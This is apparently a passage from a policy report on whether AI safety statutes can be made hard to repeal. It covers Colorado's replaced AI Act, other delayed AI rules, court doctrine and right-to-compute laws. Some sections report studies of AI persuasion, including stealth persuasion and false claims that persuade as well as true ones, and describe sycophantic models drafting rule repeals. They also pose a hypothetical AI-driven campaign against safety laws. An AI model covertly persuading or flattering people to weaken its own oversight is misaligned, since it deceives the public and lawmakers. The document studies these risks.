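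In 2001, the legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn used the term "superstatute" for a law that sets up a new framework of principles or institutions, comes over time to "stick" in public culture, and influences the law well beyond its own subject. Their examples include the Sherman Act of 1890, which founded American competition law; the Civil Rights Act of 1964; and the Endangered Species Act of 1973.

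A superstatute is defined partly by the fact that it lasts, so it is partly circular to say that the Civil Rights Act lasted because it is a superstatute. Mathew McCubbins and Daniel Rodriguez questioned in 2011 how the theory accounts for entrenchment at all. Eskridge and Ferejohn do describe a process in which years of public debate and administration test a law's principles and win over some of its early opponents. But a legislature cannot know in advance which of its laws will pass that test.

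The status also does not prevent exceptions. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the Endangered Species Act required a halt to the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, because the dam threatened a small fish called the snail darter. The following year Congress left the act in force but exempted the dam through a provision in a spending bill, so the act no longer protected the river from the dam.

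Even constitutions often last by changing. Mila Versteeg and Emily Zackin compared the constitutions of democratic countries and American states in a 2016 article and found that most are revised often, unlike the US Constitution, which is short and rarely amended. Californians have amended their 1879 constitution more than 500 times. Versteeg and Zackin argue that people who write frequently revised constitutions distrust the officials and judges who will apply them, so they give detailed instructions and revise them as circumstances change.

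This suggests that supporters of P could keep control of an AI rule by writing precise definitions and updating them every few years, instead of trying to protect one text. But that takes an organised group that can keep winning votes, and opponents can use an easy amendment procedure too.

### Colorado's AI Act

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to regulate the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and health care. Its law required developers and the organisations using their systems to assess and disclose the risk of discrimination. Although it was a consumer protection law and not a frontier safety law like California's, it is the clearest case so far of a legislature abandoning a major AI statute.

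Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the law from the start, and attempts to amend it in the 2025 regular session failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis then asked legislators to take it up in a special session that August, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The sponsors announced a compromise, but business and technology leaders opposed it and the deal collapsed. According to TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, the sponsors saw no way to get the deal through the Senate and settled for moving the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The Senate passed the delay by 32 votes to 2, and Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

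School districts and technology companies called the law too burdensome, and in the autumn Polis set up a working group to revise it. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted some forms of discrimination meant to increase diversity.

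The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the legislature in less than two weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law replaces the 2024 provisions with narrower ones. From January 2027, organisations must tell people when they use automated decision-making technology to help make an important decision. Someone who is turned down can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request human review. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the rewrite leaves out the earlier law's bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

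The studies of Congress would not have predicted this repeal, because Democrats controlled both houses and the governorship throughout. The main sponsor of the 2024 law, Senator Robert Rodriguez, also sponsored its replacement, and he told CBS News that the first version had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The coalition that passed the 2024 law changed its mind under pressure from the governor, the industry, public bodies that would have had to comply, and the federal government.

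A two-thirds clause would not have saved the law either, because the replacement won far more than the 24 of 35 senators and 44 of 65 representatives it would have needed. Such a clause might still have changed the negotiations, because 12 senators could have blocked any bill that consumer groups disliked. As it was, the working group included a disability rights coalition and the state branch of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, alongside large technology companies. All of them stood behind Polis at the signing, according to TSS Colorado's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026). Rodriguez described the result as a bill "nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with". Maltzman and Shipan's findings suggest that this kind of compromise is a likely candidate for further amendment.

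### Other AI rules that changed

New York narrowed its RAISE Act before any of its duties took effect. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it, and the agreed version dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The ban was the closest provision to P in any of the three state frontier laws. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, appears to have kept its main duties intact.

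The European Union postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. In November the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package, arguing that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament and the Council agreed. Rules due to start in August 2026 will now start in December 2027, and those due in August 2027 will start in August 2028.

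An executive order is much easier to undo than a statute because a president can revoke it without a vote in Congress. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Parts of the Biden administration's AI policy outlasted the order. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute it had set up in 2023 but renamed it and changed its mission. A separate 2024 memorandum required federal agencies to notify people when using AI in certain decisions and to let them opt out. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept appeals, human oversight and the lists of AI systems that agencies had been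 compiling since 2020. The lists began under Trump's first administration, which may explain their survival better than their age does.

| Rule | What changed | What it took | Had the duties begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Start delayed, August 2025 | Ordinary bill (Senate 32–2) | No |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Repealed and replaced, May 2026 | Ordinary bill (34–1 and 57–6) | No |
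| New York's RAISE Act | Narrowed before it took effect | Governor's agreement and an amending bill | No |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Agreement of Parliament and Council | No |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | President's signature | Yes |

In every case that required legislation, the duties had not yet begun. This may be partly because legislators tend to give the most disputed duties the latest start dates. But delay also prevents a law from gaining supporters. Until its duties apply, no auditor earns fees from it and nobody has used the rights it grants. Companies also have less reason to prepare. According to Maltzman and Shipan's project summary on Grantome, people who expect a law to change "will abstain from investing in compliance". Those who have not invested then have good reason to ask for another delay.

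For example, after the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to check public companies' internal financial controls. Large companies began to comply in 2004. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for small companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. Large companies, which by then had paid for new systems and hired auditors, remained subject to it.

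### Who would defend an AI safety statute?

Auditors are the most obvious allies that an AI safety law could create. Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, and P would create steady work for testing laboratories. These firms would lose income if the law were repealed. But the developers would choose and pay them, so they would want to keep the requirement but not necessarily to keep it strict. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, which limits how large the profession can grow. Sarbanes-Oxley covers thousands of companies, so it creates far more support of this kind.

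Officials can defend a law too, if the legislature gives them staff and money. An agency with its own inspectors collects evidence, trains specialists and notices when a proposed amendment would weaken its powers. Without those resources, a duty can remain in force but have little effect. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm agency compliance with fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

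Developers that already comply might also oppose repeal, as they may want their competitors to bear the same costs. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. But compliance protects a law only to the extent that the money is already spent. Once a company has written a safety framework and set up a system for reporting incidents, maintaining them is fairly cheap, so repeal would save it little. P, by contrast, requires another test for every new model, so repeal would save the developer money and time with each release, however much it had spent on earlier tests.

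AI safety statutes mainly lack a large group of people who know they benefit from them. A pensioner would notice a missing Social Security payment, but nobody can point to the disaster that a safety test prevented. The cost, by contrast, falls on a few companies that can calculate it exactly. Adam's Law has an advantage because it protects an identifiable group, children, and lets families sue when a company breaks certain rules. A frontier safety law could gain some of the same advantage by giving employees who report dangers, or people harmed by an untested model, rights they can enforce themselves.

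Changing who belongs to the political community does little to help P last. Levinson and Sachs mention that a climate coalition might drive polluting industries abroad and so remove them from domestic politics. A state that drove out its AI developers would lose some opponents of P, but also much of its practical power over the companies P is meant to regulate.

A sponsor therefore has more to gain from an early start date than from R. If outside testing began within a few months, even for a small number of models, testing laboratories would have contracts and the agency would have results to publish before the next legislature met. An early start may not be enough, since developers had been reporting to the government under the 2023 executive order for about a year when Trump ended the duty. But he could do that alone, while repealing a statute would require a vote that its new defenders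 could oppose.

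## Would an entrenched statute withstand a repeal driven by AI?

Suppose R is valid after all, so that repealing P takes two-thirds of each house, and judges accept this. R would then save P only if P's opponents could reach a simple majority but not two-thirds, and had no easier way to get what they wanted. AI might help them both to win votes and to find ways around P that need no repeal.

### What AI persuasion has achieved

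In text conversations, AI systems change people's minds about policy more than expert human persuaders do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

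Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Debaters who returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them still lost to it. They matched it only when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

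However, the average shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A lobbyist can talk to legislators shortly before a vote, but a campaign to change what the public thinks about outside testing would have to keep going.

Hidden persuasion appears to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21. Velez,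 Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

Legislators do sit through arguments, since hearing from lobbyists is part of their job, so the larger figure may be more relevant to them. The closest thing to a test on legislators was a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent 7,200 American state legislators about 35,000 emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the reply rates differed by only 2 per cent. Legislators' offices apparently couldn't tell the two kinds of email apart, though a reply doesn't show that an email would change a legislator's vote.

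AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. A campaign to repeal P at the ballot in California would also start by collecting signatures. But the study's participants were paid to talk to the AI, and a campaign would first have to get strangers to talk to its AI.

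Before the 2026 midterm elections, a growing number of candidates used chatbots that could hold thousands of text conversations a day with voters, sometimes to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One was Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who wanted to restrict new data centres and described himself as "pretty against AI". It is unclear whether such campaigns work. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion succeeding outside studies, and Simon (2026) also thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that real influence may be harder to achieve.

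There appears to be no documented case of AI persuasion changing a legislative vote, let alone causing the repeal of an AI safety law. Colorado's repeal had ordinary political causes, and there is no known case of an AI system trying on its own to get such a law repealed.

### AI as a drafter of rules and repeals

There is much firmer evidence that governments use AI to choose rules for repeal and to write new ones, most of it about US federal agencies. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk had led, planned to have an AI tool review about 200,000 federal regulations and mark half of them for deletion. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing the Washington Post, adds that the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks.

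For each rule, the tool recommended that officials at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) keep it, delete it or delete part of it. FedScoop reported that lawyers were to review the suggestions and staff were to make the final decision. The tool could also write the replacement. According to slides from HUD (2026), after staff selected which arguments from the public's comments to use, they could request a final rule and receive a draft by email within a few minutes.

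ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and said, "We want good enough." A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026).

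In all these cases officials chose the goal and, at least formally, made the final decision. Ascher warns that this check may be weak. Language models tend to produce the answers users want, and busy reviewers may defer to confident, well-written text. A model instructed to look for unnecessary rules will probably flag many, and an official who receives a hundred recommendations a day cannot study each one.

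In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously adopted an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. No comparable example involves the repeal of an AI law. The entrenchment rule would change how many members had to vote for such a repeal, but not how the bill was written.

### How many members must a campaign win over?

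In a house of 100 members where 40 already favour repealing the statute, a campaign for repeal has to win 11 of the other 60 members, or 18 per cent of them, to reach a simple majority of 51. If the statute is entrenched so that repeal requires a two-thirds majority of 67, the campaign has to win 27 of them, or 45 per cent.

If the 60 members decide independently, this difference matters a great deal. Suppose the campaign has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each of them. It would win about 18 on average, which is more than the 11 needed for a simple majority but fewer than the 27 needed for two-thirds. Repeal would have about a 99 per cent chance of getting a simple majority and about a 1 per cent chance of getting a two-thirds majority.

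Legislators rarely decide so independently. They follow party leaders, read the same briefings and take advice from colleagues they trust. Suppose the 60 belong to three groups of 20, each of which votes as its leader does. The campaign must persuade one leader to get a simple majority and two to get two-thirds. With the same 30 per cent chance of persuading each leader, repeal now gets a simple majority 66 per cent of the time and two-thirds 22 per cent of the time. If all 60 follow a single leader, R makes no difference.

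| How the other 60 members decide | Chance of a simple majority | Chance of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 99% | 1% |
| In three groups of 20 | 66% | 22% |
| All together | 30% | 30% |

AI could push a legislature towards the bottom of the table. If most members' offices relied on the same two or three models to summarise bills, a slanted summary of the repeal bill would reach nearly all members at once. The eight-week experiment suggests that a subtle slant in conversation would have little effect, but a summary may be all that a busy member reads before voting. R is less useful against influence that reaches members all together than against lobbying that wins them over one at a time.

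Even a rate of 45 per cent is conceivable. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. Legislators will be harder to persuade than survey participants because they have voting records and answer to their parties. P's defenders can also use AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Here, those companies would include the developers that P regulates.

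The two-thirds rule protects P just as well if P is a bad law, because 34 members can keep it in force. Suppose outside tests turn out to be useless and 80 of the 100 members want to end them. Under majority rule, P's defenders would have to win back 30 of the 80. Under R, they would need only 14, because the remaining 66 votes would be too few for repeal. Fourteen of 80 is about 18 per cent, the same share that a campaign for repeal must persuade under majority rule. A testing laboratory that earned its fees from P, or a large developer that could afford the tests more easily than its rivals, might well pay for a campaign to keep P and run it with AI.

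### A clause against repeals made by AI

R treats a repeal that AI drove like any other. A sponsor could try to single it out with a further clause, unrelated to the amendment clause labelled A in the Californian example:

(A) A repeal of P or R is void if an AI system drafted or promoted it.

Read literally, a clause voiding any repeal that AI helped draft or promote would void almost any future repeal, since someone in a legislator's office will have used AI to check the bill and some supporter will have asked a chatbot for a slogan. The clause would also be easy to abuse. A defender of the entrenched statute could have a model write a leaflet in favour of the repeal, then argue in court that AI had promoted it. A narrower clause might apply only where AI wrote a substantial part of the bill, but a court would then have to find out how legislators and their staff had drafted it.

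American federal courts refuse to make that kind of inquiry. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), the source of the enrolled-bill rule, importers argued that the Tariff Act of 1890 was void because the text the president signed lacked a section that both houses had passed. The Supreme Court accepted the signed text and would not check it against the houses' journals or committee reports. The justices thought checking would disrespect an equal branch of government and leave people unsure which statutes were valid.

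Courts have followed the rule even when nobody disputed the mistake. In 2006 a Senate clerk sent the House a budget bill under which Medicare would pay to rent certain medical equipment for 36 months, although the Senate had approved 13. The House passed the version with 36, the clerk changed the number back, and President Bush signed a text that said 13. The two houses had never passed the same bill, yet federal courts rejected challenges to the law. Given those rulings, courts are unlikely to investigate which software wrote a bill.

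In *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974), the House of Lords unanimously refused to let George Pickin try to prove that the board had misled Parliament to get a 1968 Act passed. Pickin had bought a small piece of land beside a disused railway line in Somerset. An 1836 Act gave the land beneath an abandoned line to its neighbours, but the 1968 Act, which the board had promoted, took that right away. A campaign group that accused an AI company of using its models to mislead Parliament would be making much the same complaint.

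Parliamentary privilege would also keep out most of the evidence. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from being questioned outside Congress about their legislative work, and in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) the Supreme Court extended this protection to their aides, who would probably do most of the AI-assisted drafting. A lobbying firm's files have much less protection. A court might learn from them that a company's model wrote a draft, but would still have to trace the draft into the bill members voted on.

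That would be difficult even with full access. Many people edit a bill, and when someone rewrites a model's sentence, little trace of the model remains. The records may also not exist. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that, under National Archives guidance, federal agencies need not apply their usual retention rules to AI that staff use for "personal convenience". The guidance does not cover Congress, which is exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act.

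Courts have nevertheless enforced some prescribed procedures. The judges only had to know whether a referendum had taken place in *Trethowan* and whether two houses had sat together in *Harris*, and nobody disputed the answers. In *Ranasinghe*, the Ceylon bill lacked the Speaker's certificate. A court can establish these facts without asking how a bill came about.

Judges look further when a constitution requires it. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court was willing to decide whether a revenue law had started in the House, as the US Constitution demands, and said that *Field* does not apply where a constitutional provision is at stake. Lower courts read that exception narrowly in the dispute over the 2006 budget bill. South Africa's Constitutional Court went much further in *Doctors for Life* (2006), striking down two health statutes because one house of Parliament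 had not done enough to meet its constitutional duty to involve the public. A would require an inquiry at least as intrusive, with only a statute to authorize it.

A drafter could make A easier to enforce by relying on a document instead. For example, a repeal of P might take effect only if the Speaker certified that its sponsors had published a list of the AI systems they used. A court could check that the certificate existed but not that the list was complete, and the Speaker would often belong to the majority that wanted the repeal. Such a clause would give journalists and opponents a list to examine before the vote, but it would not stop a determined majority.

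A similar clause might have more force against agency regulations. US courts review an agency's records and can strike down a regulation if the agency has not given adequate reasons for it. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions linked to AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) raises the concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If P left the details of testing to an agency, a rule requiring the agency to disclose and justify its use of AI would cover the kind of AI-assisted drafting officials already do.

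### Undoing P without repealing it

P's opponents may not need to repeal it. Posner and Vermeule list four ways to let cyclists into a park without contradicting its ban on bicycles, and each has a counterpart for P.

| Bicycles in the park | Untested frontier models |
|---|---|
| Define a bicycle as a two-wheeler made before 1900 | Raise the computing threshold until no current model counts as "frontier" |
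| Fine police officers who ticket cyclists, or order them to deal with litter instead | Cut the safety agency's budget, or order it to deal with consumer complaints instead |
| Give anyone fined for cycling a 10 per cent cut in property tax | Give any developer fined for skipping the test a tax credit |
| Close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area" | Declare that offering a model as a "research preview" is not a release |

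Posner and Vermeule do not think these examples undermine the case for entrenchment. Courts constantly have to recognise conflicts that indirect wording conceals, as when a state law obstructs a federal one without openly contradicting it, or a company arranges a sale to avoid tax. If the possibility of evasion made entrenchment pointless, they argue, it would make constitutions and ordinary statutes pointless too.

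They are right about crude redefinition and renaming. A court that accepted R could compare the new text with P, see that the "research preview" was an ordinary release, and treat the bill as an amendment that would need a two-thirds vote. A modest increase in the computing threshold would be harder to judge, as it would be under California's purpose test.

P can also lose its effect through inaction. Suppose its definition of "frontier model" depends on computing power, and developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth as much. The new models would fall outside P without any vote. Because R covers amendments, 34 members could then block a bill to cover the new models, so R would help the people it was meant to restrain.

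The reply is weakest on money, because a budget can undermine P without contradicting its text. Federal law lets Americans who have lost their gun rights through a conviction apply to recover them. In 1992 Congress barred the bureau that handles these applications from spending money on those from individuals, and it renewed the bar year after year. Thomas Bean, a Texan gun dealer, lost his rights after Mexican officials found ammunition in his car. The bureau returned his application unprocessed, and in *United States v. Bean* (2002) the Supreme Court held that judges could not grant it instead. The right to apply remained in the statute throughout. Congress could likewise neutralise P by forbidding the safety agency to spend money enforcing it.

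A president can sometimes achieve the same result without Congress. In April 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The bill passed the House 360 to 58 and the Senate 79 to 18, well over two-thirds in each, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. On 20 January 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times. A clause like R would not have helped, because nobody tried to repeal the law. Such a decision is also hard to challenge in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners failed to make the government act against the drugs used in lethal injections, and American courts have since presumed that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce a law.

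In Britain, ministers might never bring P into force. Many Acts take effect only when the government makes an order, and it has never made one for the Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter. A drafter can avoid this by writing a start date into P.

Exemptions are harder to classify. The SANDBOX Act, a bill by Senator Ted Cruz, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* describes it as an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. A similar law covering an entrenched safety statute would leave the statute's text alone and let an official excuse one developer after another. If the entrenchment were binding, a court might treat a new waiver power as an amendment. That would be harder if the official relied on a power in an older statute, or if every waiver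 was short and plausibly justified.

Finding such a power used to take lawyers who knew the statute book well. A tool that can sort a thousand housing rules in two weeks could presumably search federal law for forgotten waivers and for definitions that P borrows from other statutes. P's defenders could run the same search on every new bill, and would probably notice a changed definition. AI would help them less if the agency never brought an enforcement case, and giving people harmed by untested models a right to sue would help more.

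A spending ban, a tax credit, or a new definition that escaped a court's notice would each need 51 votes in the house of 100. A campaign that could win over 11 of the 60 members but not 27 would therefore target the agency's budget instead of R.

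## Should AI safety rules be hard to repeal?

Even if an entrenchment clause could hold off a repeal campaign, the safety rule it protects might not deserve the protection. Any entrenched law lets an old majority overrule a new one. Whether that is worth accepting for an AI safety rule depends on how much damage a mistaken repeal could do and how likely the rule is to be wrong.

### Harm that re-enactment cannot undo

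Majority rule normally makes bad decisions tolerable because a later majority can correct them. If Congress abolishes a tax and regrets it, it can bring the tax back a year later, having lost a year's revenue. A mistaken repeal of P could do far more harm, and Congress might be unable to undo it. Suppose a developer responds by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of an untested model. If the model can guide amateurs in making a dangerous virus, re-enacting P would not recall the copies.

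Even without a catastrophe, a problem can become hard to reverse. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Skladany points out that problems are harder to stop once they affect more people and need more resources to fix. Skladany is arguing for early legislation, but the same reasoning applies to a repeal that legislators later regret.

Keeping a rule can do irreversible harm too. If testing delays a model that would have helped researchers find a cancer drug, some patients may die waiting. The argument is therefore strongest for rules that do little harm compared with the danger they address. P may be such a rule if a test takes a few weeks. A ban on all frontier models would be much harder to justify this way, because it would also block all the good the models could have done.

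### Power and trust

A later legislature usually knows more, but it may also depend more on the industry it regulates. Skladany warns that slow regulation could create "a new cadre of billionaires ready to capture future regulatory processes". If AI companies become much richer between 2027 and 2031, the 2027 Congress may be freer to regulate them than the 2031 Congress, and a 2031 vote for repeal would be weaker evidence of what the public wants.

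In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) starts from the same fear of capture but reaches the opposite conclusion. Large technology companies already shape the rules meant to restrain them, and a premature rule can protect established firms from new competitors. Entrenching such a rule would preserve that advantage. The companies' part in drafting Adam's Law suggests this concern is realistic. The argument from growing power therefore supports protecting a rule only if the companies did not write it to suit themselves.

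Companies may also be more willing to accept a limit if they expect it to last. According to Skladany, many AI engineers admit that, without safety regulation, they give safeguards too little thought because they fear falling behind less careful competitors. A developer might welcome outside tests that bind every competitor. But if it expects Congress to repeal them within four years, it has more reason to spend those years preparing to compete without them.

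*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the same problem between countries. It considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack first. Such a promise is hard to believe because the country's power may grow until breaking the promise is worth almost any penalty, and because its leaders may change or come to want different things.

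R would protect the commitment better against a change of leaders than against a growth in power, because a new president with a bare majority in Congress could not drop it. But if breaking the commitment brought a large enough advantage, two-thirds of each house might vote to do so. Foreign governments would also have to believe that American courts would enforce R, and at present they have no reason to. Patell and Guest add that a rival may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes, for example if it expects to catch up. That favours a commitment lasting a fixed number of years over a permanent one.

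### Rules written too early

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that legislators are much more likely to err by regulating AI too soon than too late. It calls statutes "sticky" because businesses adapt to a new law and the people who earn a living from compliance then defend it. It compares passing durable, technology-specific laws while AI is changing so quickly to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake".

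Dickinson and Frazier's main AI example is the computing threshold. New York's RAISE Act and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used computing power to single out the largest models. Dickinson and Frazier expect many more models to cross such thresholds than the drafters intended, and doubt that computing power is a reliable measure of danger. They also cite an older California rule on the flammability of furniture, which in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers used flame-retardant chemicals to meet it, and people understood the harm these chemicals did to health only later.

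AI laws have so far been easier to change than this account suggests. Colorado, New York and the EU all revised theirs, though they did so before the disputed duties had begun. The warning may apply better to P once testing laboratories depend on P for their income.

Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on courts, which can apply existing rules on negligence, defective products and defamation to AI. Judges decide on real facts and can adjust the law case by case. This works well for harms that money can repair but poorly for the irreversible harms that motivate entrenchment, since a court acts after the damage and a bankrupt developer cannot compensate thousands of victims. Dickinson and Frazier do accept "targeted, temporary statutes" where novel, systemic risks emerge.

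Legislators can write confidently about unsettled questions, as state laws on AI consciousness show. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, counts at least nine states whose legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House approved another in March 2026 by 94 to 2. None has a sunset clause or provides for scientific review.

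Some of these bills had little to do with AI research. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to a river, a state legislator proposed banning legal status for various nonhuman things, including AI, weather and astronomical objects.

Rost says that none of today's AI systems is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, and doesn't argue that the laws are wrong about them. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The text of a law doesn't show whether its answer is right, and these laws include no way to correct a wrong one.

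A simple majority can repeal any of these laws, so Rost overstates their effect in saying that they close the question "permanently". But legislators may never return to the subject, and a clause like R would make a correction even harder.

### The right to compute

Entrenchment can protect freedom from regulation just as well as it protects safety rules. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Montana was the first state to enact such a right, in April 2025. The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights.

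The Montana Legislature defined restrictions to include any "law", "test" or "permit", so a Montana version of P would be covered. P's defenders could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. They would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would do, and a developer would reply that publishing its own test results was enough. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which promotes these laws, treat a vague approval process before a company can deploy advanced AI as an infringement of the right.

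The act contains one safety duty. Organisations that use certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy. An earlier version of the bill's title referred to "shutdown capabilities" instead, but the legislature replaced that requirement.

Supporters of right-to-compute laws disagree about whom these laws bind. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* describes Montana's act as requiring the legislature to justify restrictions with evidence. The act's text gives this reading some support because it covers "any branch" of state government. But the act is an ordinary statute, so if a later legislature enacted a conflicting restriction, the newer and more specific law would prevail. The Ohio General Assembly's bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, would restrain state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the legislature.

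Montana's legislators also included a finding that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression "embody" a right to use computing. If the state's supreme court agreed, that right would bind later legislatures as constitutional law. The court would have to decide this for itself, because a legislature cannot settle what the constitution means by statute.

The act has more force against cities, which rank below the state. Local officials complain that it limits their power to regulate data centres (Vanderby (2026), *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation*). In October 2026 the Missoula city council broadened its definition of a data centre to close what staff called a "loophole" (Weiss (2026), *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). A local company, CubCloud AI, sued, arguing that the city's restrictions violate the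 act (Fairbanks (2026), *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The case appears to be undecided.

A proposed amendment to New Hampshire's constitution would have gone much further. Under the text in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025), the right to use "computation resources" could not "be infringed" and no law could "unreasonably burden" it. The amendment needed approval from two-thirds of those voting on it in November 2026. Once adopted, it would have been harder to remove than a law protected by R, because removing it would have required another amendment, approved by three-fifths of each house and two-thirds of the voters. The proposal never reached the ballot because the full House killed it on 7 January 2026, after a House committee voted 17 to 0 against it, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). No other state appears to have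 such an amendment pending as of December 2026.

New Hampshire's House passed an ordinary right-to-compute bill in March. Barkley and Chinault describe how its sponsor, Keith Ammon, had an AI tool give audio testimony at the committee hearing. This is an example of an AI system taking part in a debate about limits on AI regulation, but not of AI acting on its own to loosen its rules, because a legislator arranged the testimony. The Senate sent the bill for further study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), and it did not become law.

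Montana seems to be the only state with a right-to-compute law in force. Ohio's bill got through committee in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the House had not passed it by August. It will lapse at the end of the year unless both houses approve it. Legislators in South Carolina and South Dakota have considered similar measures, and one in Idaho failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* and Barkley and Chinault. More bills may follow, because ALEC, a group that drafts bills for state legislators to copy, has published a model *Right to Compute Act*.

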